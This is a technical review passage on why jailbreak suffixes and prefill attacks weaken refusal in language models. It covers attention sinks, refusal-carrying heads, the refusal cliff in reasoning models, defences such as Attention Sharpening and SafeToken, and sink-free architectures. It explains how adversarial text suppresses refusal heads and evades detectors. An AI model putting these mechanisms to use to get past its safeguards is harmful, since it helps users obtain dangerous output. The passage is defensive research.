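Arditi and colleagues studied the effect of one adversarial text on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses, alone, with the adversarial text, and with random text of the same length. At the last token before the answer, the residual stream pointed strongly along the refusal direction both for the instructions alone and with random text. With the adversarial text, its similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

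The researchers then looked at the eight heads that write most to the refusal direction. With the adversarial text, these heads wrote much less to it, and their attention moved from the instruction to the added tokens.

The random text controls for the longer prompt and the extra tokens each head can attend to, so the loss of the refusal signal must depend on something particular to the adversarial text. The comparison does not show that the shift of attention causes the loss, because the two texts may differ in many other ways. A stronger test would restore the heads' original attention to the instruction, leave the adversarial text in place and check whether refusal returns. The study also adds up attention over the whole added text, so it can't show whether one sink receives most of that attention or many tokens share it.

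According to the abstract of *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, listed on the ICML 2026 website, adversarial text tends to contain its own attention sinks, and weakening them cut attack success by up to 84%. If this is a relative reduction, a 50% success rate would fall to 8%. The 84% is the best case across several models and attacks, so the typical reduction may be much smaller.

A sink inside the prompt can't prevent refusal by itself, since digits and punctuation marks can become sinks in ordinary text too. The effect on refusal depends on whether the heads that carry the refusal signal attend to the sink.

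A method from Wong and colleagues could test this. They replaced the early-layer vectors of tokens that were about to become sinks with the average vector of ordinary tokens, which often kept the sinks from forming. Researchers could do the same to a sink in adversarial text and, as a control, to an ordinary token in the same text. If refusal returned only when the sink's vector was replaced, the sink would be the likely cause of the loss of refusal.

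### Dilution or writing

A sink in the added text could weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request (dilution) or by adding a value that pushes against refusal (writing). *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) offers some evidence on dilution by ordinary text. The paper's detector recognises harmful prompts from the last token's vector in Llama-8B. Adding 50 harmless tokens lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 1.3 points from 86.3, and adding 200 lowered it by 4.8 points.

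Adding ordinary text to a prompt only slightly dilutes a head's attention to a word in the request, but a sink can dilute it far more. Suppose the head gives the word an attention score of 8, and the other tokens are negligible. If 200 added tokens each have a score of 0, the word keeps 94% of the attention. Adding a single token with a score of 9 instead would reduce that to 27%.

The argument that heads write information from a sink into the residual stream depends on the sink's value vector, which can carry information about the request when the sink is inside the prompt. However, if the sinks in adversarial text resemble the BOS token as closely as the secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues studied, their value vectors should also be short, and each head would write little.

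The abstract of *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* attributes the effect to changes along the refusal direction that accumulate over the layers. The wording suggests writing, though dilution would also change the residual stream along that direction, because less of the request's signal reaches it. How the researchers weakened the sinks also matters, because shrinking a sink's value vector would reverse only the writing.

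Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, measured how much individual tokens contribute to refusal. They used 176 pairs of prompts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 378 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. In each pair, the model refused the original request but complied when it came with adversarial text. They traced the refusal direction back through the value and output matrices of earlier layers and compared each head's contribution along it.

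Of the 416 heads in the first 13 layers of Llama-3, 21 pushed less towards refusal under attack and 17 pushed more. Another 80 responded similarly to harmful requests with and without the adversarial text. Llama-2 had a similar mixture. In both models, most of the weakened heads were in the first four layers and most of the strengthened ones were in layers 5 to 12, counting from zero.

To find out why, Yin and colleagues gave each token $k$ a standardised contribution:

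$$z_k = A_{ik}\,\frac{c_k-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $i$ is the position at the end of the instruction, $c_k$ is the token's contribution at full attention, as before, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's push on harmless prompts. In the weakened heads, the adversarial text had a median total of about −1.5, while the words of the request were close to zero. In the strengthened heads, the adversarial text had a median of about +1.5.

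The researchers conclude that the added text actively suppresses the first group. But the formula subtracts $\mu$ from every token's contribution, so a token that contributes nothing can still get a negative score. The following example uses invented numbers with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$.

| Tokens | Attention | Contribution $c_k$ | Actual push | Standardised contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
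| Request | 10% | 6 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Adversarial text | 80% | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Other tokens | 10% | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

The adversarial text scores −1.6 even though it adds nothing along the refusal direction and only draws attention away from the request. If $\mu$ were 0, the same score would require a contribution of −2, which would mean the text was writing against the refusal direction. The unstandardised contributions would distinguish the two cases.

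Yin and colleagues also directly shifted the weakened heads' outputs away from refusal on harmful requests without adversarial text. Llama-3 then gave harmful answers to 99.5% of the requests and Llama-2 to 83.7%, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% when the researchers changed the same number of random heads. A small group of heads can therefore control whether these models refuse. The intervention shows that adding a signal against refusal is enough to prevent most refusals, but it doesn't test whether losing the request's signal would also be enough.

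### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the request loses during an attack. If $R$ is the set of tokens in the request and $i$ is the last token before the answer, the attention rate of a head is

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{\sum_{j\in R} A_{ij}\ \text{with added text}}{\sum_{j\in R} A_{ij}\ \text{for the request alone}} .$$

They used 100 harmful requests and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the median attention rate was about 0.8 with an early, ineffective version of the added text and about 0.3 with the final version, which was equally long. As in the comparison with random text, length can explain only a small part of the drop. The rate also fell in two other kinds of attack, one that recasts the request as a different task and one that places example conversations before it. As Hu and colleagues replaced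 more of the added text with a placeholder, the attacks succeeded less often and attention to the request rose again.

The attention rate doesn't reflect how much attention a head originally paid to the request. A head whose attention to the request falls from 40% to 12% has a rate of 0.3, and so does one that goes from 1% to 0.3%, but only the first has lost much information. Since most heads in such models attend mainly to the first token, the median rate may largely describe heads that contribute little to refusal. The rate also doesn't show whether the lost attention went to the BOS token, to a sink in the added text or to many tokens at once.

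Attention may matter less in other attacks. Li, Wu and Liu (2026) found in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* that when unusual tokenisation weakened refusal, attention to safety-relevant tokens did not predict the loss of refusal in any of five model families, with rank correlations below 0.3.

### Sharpening the attention

Hu and colleagues propose a defence called Attention Sharpening, which makes the differences between attention weights larger. While the model writes its answer, the defence divides the scores of the $n$ prompt tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1:

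$$A'_{ij} = \left(\sum_{k\le n} A_{ik}\right)\frac{e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_{k\le n} e^{s_{ik}/T}} .$$

The first factor keeps the total attention to the prompt unchanged but redistributes it among the prompt's tokens, favoring those that already had high weights. This doesn't always help the request, as two invented heads with $T = 0.4$ show.

| Tokens | First head, before | First head, after | Second head, before | Second head, after |
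|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS token | 20% | 10.6% | 50% | 77.0% |
| Word in the request | 40% | 60.0% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Sink in the added text | 30% | 29.2% | 30% | 21.5% |
| Five other tokens together | 10% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.1% |

Sharpening strengthens the request's signal in the first head but almost removes it in the second, where the BOS token already had the highest weight. In the second case, the defence can still prevent harm and lower attack success without causing a refusal. Hu and colleagues point out that if attention concentrates on the adversarial text, the model may miss what the user wants and give an answer that doesn't serve the harmful purpose.

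The table compares Attention Sharpening with Token Highlighter, an earlier defence that weakens the embeddings of tokens it identifies as important to an attack. The win rate is the percentage of 805 ordinary prompts on which GPT-4 picks the model's answer over an older model's.

| Model | Attack success: Sharpening | Attack success: Highlighter | Win rate: no defence | Win rate: Sharpening | Win rate: Highlighter |
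|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 76% | 79.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 64% | 79.1 | 76.0 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 28% | 86.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 25% | 87.1 | 84.4 | 87.4 |

Without a defence, attack success was 100%, because the test contained only prompts that had already worked. This makes the reductions look larger than they are. The models' output is partly random, so some of these prompts would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence.

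On average, Attention Sharpening lowered attack success to 51% and reduced the win rate by 2.4 points. Token Highlighter did slightly better on both measures, lowering attack success to 48% and the win rate by only 0.2 points. SmoothLLM, a defence that combines the answers to several randomly altered copies of the prompt, lowered attack success to 29%, but its win rate was only 66.1. The main advantage of Attention Sharpening is that it needs no extra passes through the model or extra memory.

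Hu and colleagues also tested attacks prepared against the defended models. The average success rate was 42% without the defence, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of the reduction came from models that were easy to attack. At the lowest temperature, success fell from 63% to 11% in Qwen but only from 11% to 9% in Llama. Lower temperatures also reduced the win rate, which does not measure over-refusal.

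Another approach is to reduce the influence of the adversarial text itself. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that this at least halved attack success with little loss of usefulness.

### Harmfulness features that survive

Even after a successful attack, a model can retain much of the information that a request is harmful. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads activations throughout the network and requires no training. They compared it with the model's own refusals on ten collections of prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. The table gives macro-F1, the average F1 score for the two classes, on all ten collections and on SALAD-Bench, which contains adversarial prompts.

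| Model | Refusals, all | Detector, all | Refusals, SALAD-Bench | Detector, SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 | 0.270 | 0.976 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 | 0.437 | 0.985 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 | 0.581 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 | 0.887 | 0.964 |

In Gemma and Qwen, a detector based on the activations distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones far better than the models' refusals do. The advantage is smaller in the Llama models. On the adversarial part of HarmBench, Llama-2-7B's refusals do slightly better than the detector (0.832 compared with 0.797).

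Attacks weaken the signal. The average size of the heads' push in the middle layers fell by 44% in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3. When Yin and colleagues also suppressed the strengthened heads, it fell by a further 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3, so those heads account for part of the push that remained after the attacks. But the average ignores the sign of each push, so a head that pushes against refusal also counts as active.

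These results are compatible with the collapse that Arditi and colleagues observed along the refusal direction at the last token. A detector can combine traces of harm from many heads and MLPs, but refusal depends on how later layers use those traces. A feature that researchers can detect may therefore have little effect on the answer.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a defence that uses such a feature. When a detector fires, the defence adds a vector that strengthens refusal. In Mistral-7B, the detector fired on all 100 attacked prompts. Attack success fell from 41% to 18%, and over-refusal stayed at 11%. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 measured these success rates. A second judge, which assesses the whole answer, measured only 16% attack success without the defence, so the size of the benefit depends on the judge.

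The researchers then tested adversarial text prepared with knowledge of the defence. It was no more effective than the original text against the undefended model, but it could evade the detector. Harmfulness features may therefore survive attacks on refusal but remain vulnerable to attacks on the features themselves. Yin and colleagues tested their detector on existing collections of prompts, which were not written to evade it.

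## Interventions at the first position and at the start of the answer

Researchers use "the first token" to mean either the first token of the input, where the sink usually is, or the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether a chat model refuses. For the request "Write a phishing email", the first input token is the BOS token, whose vector is the same for every request. The first answer token might be "I" or "Subject", depending on the vector at the closing marker, a position that can attend to the whole request.

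The closing marker's attention to the BOS token connects the first position to the start of the answer. A safety method that acts at the start of the answer can therefore succeed without involving the sink.

### The first words of an answer

Qi and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2 and Gemma models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. According to the summary in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), they found that standard safety training often concentrates its effect in the first few answer tokens. A model trained this way may refuse when it chooses its own opening but give harmful instructions under a prefill attack, in which an attacker supplies the first words, such as "Sure, here is". Qi and colleagues argue that safety training is harder to get around if developers protect the model's probabilities for those first tokens, and they designed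 a fine-tuning loss to do this.

How far the effect reaches into the answer depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compares a staged training method with standard DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and measures how strongly each method suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression in three models was 3.3 with DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. Models trained with the staged method also resisted prefill attacks better.

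A model's internal vectors can also indicate harm late in an answer, even when the model keeps writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The vectors at these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text much more clearly than the vector at the last token the model had written, and the difference grew as the answer got longer. An inserted newline worked far less well. The vectors at the template tokens can reflect harm in the earlier text because these tokens can attend to everything before them.

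### A safety token in two positions

Reasoning models write out a train of thought before their final answer, so their first generated token opens the reasoning. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared three such models from DeepSeek with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same families. They selected attention heads involved in refusal in the instruction-tuned models, switched them off and used the resulting changes in the residual stream to derive a refusal vector $v_l$ for each of the $L$ layers. The refusal signal at token $t$ is

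$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t}\cdot v_l ,$$

where $h_{l,t}$ is the token's vector in layer $l$. On harmful prompts, the two kinds of model had fairly similar signals up to the end of the prompt. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the instruction-tuned models and dropped sharply in the reasoning models.

Yang and colleagues measure the drop as the increase in the gap between the two models' signals, divided by the average of the four signals involved. For example, if the instruction-tuned model has a signal of 10 both before and at the first generated token, while the reasoning model's signal falls from 9 to 2, the gap grows from 1 to 8. The average signal is 7.75, so the drop is about 90%. On 100 harmful prompts, the drop averaged 189% for the 8-billion-parameter model (R1-8B), 100% for R1-14B and 20% for R1-7B.

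Part of this gap may arise because the comparison is often between vectors at different words. The reasoning models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse, whereas the instruction-tuned models often begin a refusal with "I". R1-8B's signal also drops noticeably on harmless prompts. The size of the drop does not predict how unsafe a model is, either. R1-7B has a much smaller drop than R1-8B but a higher attack success rate on StrongReject, a collection of harmful requests (49.2% compared with 37.4%).

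The interventions are better evidence that the start of the reasoning matters. When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety", attack success fell to 20.1% in R1-7B and 4.5% in R1-8B. It fell slightly less, to 24.6% and 10.5%, with the sentence "Let's think about safety first." These openings give the model a topic to reason about, so they may help without restoring the refusal signal. Adding the refusal vectors at the first generated token avoids this problem and lowered attack success to 15.0% and 7.4%.

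Yang and colleagues propose a defence, SafeToken, that replaces the word with a learned embedding. They added one artificial token after the prompt and trained only its embedding (4,096 numbers in R1-8B) on 1,000 examples. To test the effect of position, they trained another token in the same way but put it at the front of the user's prompt. The table gives attack success rates on StrongReject and AdvBench, another set of harmful requests.

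| Model and test | No added token | Token at the front of the user's prompt | Token at the start of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, StrongReject | 37.4% | 41.9% | 2.2% |
| R1-7B, StrongReject | 49.2% | 64.9% | 4.8% |
| R1-8B, AdvBench | 35.0% | 37.9% | 0.6% |
| R1-7B, AdvBench | 50.3% | 56.4% | 2.5% |

Placing the learned token at the front made the models slightly to considerably less safe than using no token. One likely reason is that a token there comes before the request and can't attend to it, whereas a token after the prompt can. Yang and colleagues also used the same training settings for both positions, which may have favoured the later one.

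This test doesn't show that the sink is irrelevant to refusal. The token added at the front of the user's prompt still comes after the BOS token, which Yang and colleagues didn't change or mention. They also don't report how much attention the added token received in either position.

SafeToken also raised the over-refusal score on XSTest, a test that includes harmless requests with alarming wording, from 5.2% to 11.6% in R1-8B and from 13.2% to 37.2% in R1-7B. Attacks with optimised adversarial text still succeeded 25.3% of the time against R1-8B and 16.0% of the time against R1-7B. Yang and colleagues suggest that such text interferes with the recognition of harm before the model starts to write, so a token at the start of the reasoning comes too late to prevent it.

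### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found that the refusal signal in some reasoning models drops just before the final answer starts. They trained a linear classifier on last-layer vectors to predict whether a model would refuse, then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the score rose, levelled off at about the value seen in safer models, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which are the template tokens that close the reasoning. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no drop.

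The level stretch is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of refusal at the first generated token, even though both studies tested R1-7B and R1-8B. The studies use different measures, however. Yang and colleagues average over all layers, using vectors derived from selected heads, while Yin, Leong and colleagues apply one classifier to the last layer. That classifier may respond to harmful subject matter as well as refusal, because its refusal examples came from AdvBench and its other examples from ordinary conversations. A high score during the reasoning could then mean that the model has detected harm but is not set to refuse.

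To find the source of the drop, Yin, Leong and colleagues passed each head's contribution to the residual stream through the classifier on its own:

$$s_{i,h} = W^{\top}\Delta h_{i,h} + b .$$

Here $\Delta h_{i,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $i$ adds at the position of the drop, and $W$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and bias. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Switching off 3% of the heads, chosen by this score, brought attack success below 10%. Without the intervention, the rate on the JailbreakBench requests was 32.0% for R1-8B and 31.2% for R1-7B.

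Yin, Leong and colleagues acknowledge that a head they switch off may also serve unrelated tasks, and that other parts of the model may compensate for its loss. Switching off too many heads can make the output collapse, so they switched off at most 3% of heads when generating answers, but up to 10% when measuring only the classifier's score.

They then used the drop to select training data. They ranked about 40,000 safety examples by how far the score fell from its plateau to the end of the reasoning, and trained on the 700 with the largest drops. Attack success on JailbreakBench fell to 5.0% in R1-8B and 3.0% in R1-7B, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% after training on the full set. Training on the small sample gave most of the benefit, which suggests these models already have much of what they need to refuse.

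The experiment with switched-off heads gives indirect evidence about sinks. Attending to a sink with a value of zero can also switch a head off, so more attention to the sink in these heads should increase refusals. But the heads' scores measure their output, not their attention to the sink, so the scores don't show whether weak sinks cause the drop in refusals.

### Weakening heads that refuse too readily

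The opposite problem occurs with harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a background process". In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how the last input token distributes its attention. On these requests, the token gave less attention to nouns such as "process" than it did on plainly safe or truly harmful requests, and its attention was more scattered.

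Increasing attention to the nouns did not solve the problem, even though the pattern looks like dilution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that some heads link the harmless noun to refusal and pass on a false signal of harm. To find these heads, they wrote pairs of requests with the same sentence structure but different nouns, one harmless and one harmful, and selected the heads that attended more to the harmless noun.

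Their method compares the vector at the first generated token with a stored refusal vector and with the request. If the token's vector is closer to the refusal vector by a set margin, the method multiplies the selected heads' outputs by a factor $\alpha$ below 1. They describe this as correcting the routing of attention, although scaling the outputs does not redirect the heads' attention. To preserve safety, a separate step combines two sets of next-token scores during the rest of the answer.

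On Llama-3-8B, the method scored 0.99 on XSTest, where a higher score means fewer mistaken refusals. The best of three other methods that need no training scored 0.84. The method's safety score was 0.90, within the others' range of 0.82 to 0.91. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it scored 0.92 on XSTest, while one of the other methods scored 0.93. These figures are for the complete method, so they don't isolate the effect of weakening the heads.

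Multiplying a head's output by 0.5 has the same effect as halving its attention to ordinary tokens and moving the other half to a sink with a value of zero. In the heads that Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose, more attention to such a sink should therefore reduce refusals, while in the heads behind the refusal cliff it should increase them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues sorted tokens into nouns, verbs, the last token and all others, so their measurements can't show whether the attention missing from the nouns went to the sink.

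### Rescaling attention to the first position

Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, change attention to the sink directly. They multiply the first token's attention weight $a_0$ by a factor $\gamma$ and rescale the row so that it sums to 1 again:

$$a_0' = \frac{\gamma a_0}{D}, \qquad a_i' = \frac{a_i}{D}, \qquad D = (\gamma-1)\,a_0+1 .$$

The other tokens keep their proportions to one another, so this is the shift that causes dilution. The example below uses invented numbers for one head. At full attention, "phishing" would contribute 5 along the refusal direction, and all other tokens, including BOS, contribute nothing.

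| $\gamma$ | BOS token | "Phishing" | Other tokens | Push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 2.14 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 69.2% | 23.1% | 7.7% | 1.15 |

The method has the most effect where the sink is strong. If the BOS token started with only 10% of the attention, a $\gamma$ of 1.5 would lower the weight on "phishing" by about 5% of its value, compared with 23% in the table.

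Han and colleagues scaled attention to one position at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and found that scaling the first gave the largest and most consistent gains. The best direction depended on the task, as more attention to the first token improved sentiment classification of film reviews, while less improved answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage. Heads also differed within a task, so their method, ZeroTuning, tests whether each head benefits from more attention to the first token and then rescales only the larger group, whether that is the heads that benefit or those that don't.

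With this method, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy rose from 59.6% to 71.4% on seven classification datasets and from 58.8% to 61.5% on seven multiple-choice datasets. On one of these datasets, the logical reasoning test LogiQA, Han and colleagues reported a rise from 39.4% to 42.8%. But when Zhu and colleagues later ran LogiQA with step-by-step prompting, accuracy was 42.2% without ZeroTuning and 41.5% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

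None of Han and colleagues' 15 datasets tests refusal, and their other benchmark, MT-Bench, scores general conversations. Their method chooses $\gamma$ by accuracy on a labelled task or, without labels, by the model's confidence in its predictions. Neither criterion ensures that the model still refuses harmful requests, since it can be as confident when complying as when refusing. A setting that improves sentiment analysis could therefore make the model more or less likely to refuse without anyone noticing.

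### Changing what the first position stores

In *SinkTrack*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) try to keep a model from losing track of its input by storing information about the input in the BOS token. They first replaced the BOS token's cached value vectors with an average of the prompt's embeddings, and the model produced meaningless text. We would expect this if heads rely on the sink's value vectors being small.

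Blending the prompt's average with the BOS token's existing vector worked better, but its success depended on a blending strength set by hand. In the final version of SinkTrack, the BOS token attends to features of the prompt at every fifth layer. Liu, Chen and Wang found that the token's value vectors changed, while the attention it received from generated tokens stayed almost the same. SinkTrack therefore mainly changes the information the sink passes to later tokens and barely affects dilution, which makes it useful for separating the two routes to refusal.

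The SinkTrack paper doesn't apply its method to refusal. The closest of its six datasets is SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that the given passage doesn't answer, so the model should sometimes decline. Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.7% when asked directly, 58.2% with step-by-step prompting and 79.8% with SinkTrack. The paper's headline gain of 21.6 points is over step-by-step prompting, while the gain over direct prompting is only 1.1 points. Because the score combines answerable and unanswerable questions, it doesn't show whether the model declined more often. Declining for lack of information is also different from refusing a harmful request, and the refusal directions for the two differ.

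BOS Summary lets the BOS token attend to the entire prompt in one layer. This changes both routes, so the method is harder to use for separating them. With BOS Summary, attention to the BOS token fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but by only 2 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues tested it on eight benchmarks of reasoning, reading and image understanding, none of which measures refusal.

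When the BOS token contains a summary of the prompt, the sink's contribution to refusal could vary between requests. The summary might carry evidence of harm to the start of the answer, but it would also include any adversarial text in the prompt. Running SinkTrack on harmful and harmless requests would show whether the sink's content affects refusal, and running ZeroTuning on them could show whether the amount of attention the sink receives affects it. Applying ZeroTuning only to the last prompt token's row of attention weights would test the sink's effect on the first answer token without changing how the model processes the request.

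## Refusal in models whose sink has been removed or replaced

If refusal depended on a sink at the first token, a model without such a sink should be worse at refusing. Removing the sink from a trained model breaks the model, so models trained from the start with a different form of attention are better test cases. Su and colleagues sort these designs into several families. Examples include the learned bias in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, a gate on each head's output, and Softpick, which replaces the softmax.

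### Three ways to let a head stay idle

Each head in gpt-oss has one learned number $b$, which enters the softmax as if it were the score of an extra token:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The share that belongs to $e^b$ goes to no token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that this lets a head attend to no token. The $e^b$ term acts like a sink whose value vector is zero, but MIT HAN Lab points out that a sink token has a key, so its score can vary with the query, while $b$ is the same for every query.

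Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, keep the ordinary softmax and multiply the attention output $Y$ by a gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta).$$

Here $X$ is the current token's normalised vector, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which gives numbers between 0 and 1. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses this design.

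Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, change the softmax itself:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(e^{s_{ij}}-1)}{\sum_k |e^{s_{ik}}-1|}.$$

A token with a score of zero or less gets a weight of exactly zero. A negative score still enlarges the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than 1.

In the earlier example of a head that links nouns to their modifiers, "phishing" had a score of 3, two other tokens had 1, and the rest had 0. When no token was relevant, all six scores were −3. The table applies the formulas to both cases.

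| Attention | Weight on "phishing" | Total weight on all tokens when none is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 70% | 100% |
| Softmax with $b = 2$ | 56% | 4% |
| Softpick | 85% | 0% |

None of these designs rules out dilution. In gpt-oss, the share of attention that $b$ takes writes nothing, because it has no value vector, but it still comes at the expense of the request. In a gated model, a head can lose its refusal signal without any change in attention. With one gate $g$ per head, the push towards refusal is

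$$p_i = g_i \sum_j A_{ij}\,c_j .$$

If the sum is 2.5 and adversarial text lowers the gate from 0.8 to 0.2, the push falls from 2.0 to 0.5. A sink value would not reflect this drop.

Padding a harmful request with ordinary text might weaken refusal more in a Softpick model than in a softmax model. Suppose a head gives one word a score of 3 and 200 irrelevant tokens a score of −3. The word gets 67% of the attention under softmax but only 9% under Softpick, because every irrelevant token adds 0.95 to Softpick's denominator. Zuhri and colleagues call this underscoring and suspect that it hurts their models on long texts.

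### How much of the sink remains

Zuhri and colleagues compared the designs in 340-million-parameter models, each trained for 10,000 steps. The table gives the share of sink heads by Gu and colleagues' metric, at the usual threshold of 0.3, and the largest absolute activation.

| Design | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | 270.5 |
| Softmax with $b$ fixed at 0 | 16.4% | 83.9 |
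| Learned $b$, as in gpt-oss | 8.8% | 106.6 |
| Gated attention | 2.0% | 49.1 |
| Softpick | 0.0% | 59.1 |

The learned bias $b$ looks less effective in larger models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that gpt-oss-20b still has a sink and massive activations at the BOS token, particularly in the middle layers. The paper attributes this to $b$ having no value vector, so the model still relies on the BOS token to add something like a constant. The sink's strength also rises and falls from layer to layer, possibly because every other layer attends only to the most recent 128 tokens.

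MiniMax also tried the gpt-oss design in its sparse-attention model. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, the learned term absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and MiniMax left the term out of the final model. MIT HAN Lab similarly found that a small model with $b$ fixed at 0 still needed several initial tokens in its cache to stay stable on long texts, whereas one trained with a dedicated sink token needed only that token.

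Gating works better at scale. Qiu and colleagues trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model, each on 400 billion tokens. The model has about 2.5 billion parameters active per token. The table gives the average attention to the first token and the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
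| One for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| One for each head | 7.3% | 98 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |
| Independent of the input | 36.4% | 471 |
| Unable to fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

The last row is good evidence for the off-switch explanation of sinks, because a gate that cannot close leaves the sink almost intact. The gate on the value vectors reduces the massive activations by 88% but leaves a sizeable sink, which confirms that the two don't always occur together. The most effective gate also lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, so a model trained this way can have almost no sink without performing worse.

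The effect of gating may depend on model size. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, added the gate to a model with about a million parameters and did not reproduce the drop. Changing the training objective but not the architecture did remove almost all of the sink.

Softpick eliminates the sink in longer training runs too. The share of sink heads fell from 63.4% to zero in a model with 340 million parameters and from 15.0% to zero in one with 1.8 billion. The smaller model performed about as well as its softmax counterpart. The larger one did worse, scoring 43.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, against 49.4% for its softmax counterpart. About 21% of the larger model's heads produced practically no output on nearly all tokens. The missing sink probably did not cause the poorer results,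 since Qiu and colleagues' models improved when their sinks were removed.

### The refusal scores of gpt-oss

The gated and Softpick models in these experiments are base models, so they have not been trained to refuse. gpt-oss has been trained to refuse, and OpenAI measured the share of its answers that a grading model did not label unsafe. The table shows the unweighted average across categories for each test.

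| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard disallowed requests | 99.4% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Harder conversations, closer to real use | 88.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% | 81.2% |
| Jailbreak prompts from StrongReject | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.2% | not given |

The gpt-oss models do about as well as OpenAI's closed models on the standard requests and jailbreak prompts, and slightly better on the harder conversations. Their weakest category in those conversations is advice on non-violent crime, where they score 69.2% and 65.6%, compared with 65.8% for o4-mini. A model can therefore refuse harmful requests reliably when its attention heads have an alternative to the first token for absorbing unused attention.

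gpt-oss-20b's safety scores don't show that refusal can work without a first-token sink, because the model still has one, and its learned bias may do much of what a stronger sink would do in another model. OpenAI also filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data and used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. This training could produce good scores regardless of how attention is designed. o4-mini and GPT-4o are poor controls because OpenAI has not disclosed their architecture. The scores are also OpenAI's own and count any safe answer as a success, so they don't measure how often the model refuses or over-refuses.

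The bias also doesn't seem to protect gpt-oss from harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss-120b with rewards for complying with unsafe requests to find out what an attacker could achieve. It describes this kind of training as potentially highly effective.

A cleaner test would compare two models that differ only in the gate. Qiu and colleagues trained such a pair with 1.7 billion parameters on the same 3.5 trillion tokens, narrowing the gated model's MLPs to keep the total size equal. Researchers could give both models the same refusal training and compare their refusals, over-refusals and general accuracy. If the gated model refused as well as the other, a strong first-token sink would not be necessary for refusal, at least at that size. A refusal score for Qwen3-Next could not support the same conclusion without a similar comparison.

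### Trainable gates against prompt injection

OpenAI's model card also reports that gpt-oss-20b followed system prompts less reliably than o4-mini in a test where the system prompt forbade the phrase "access granted". When a user tried to elicit the phrase, gpt-oss-20b followed the system prompt in 63.9% of cases and o4-mini in 91.7%. Prompt injection is a related problem in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or email.

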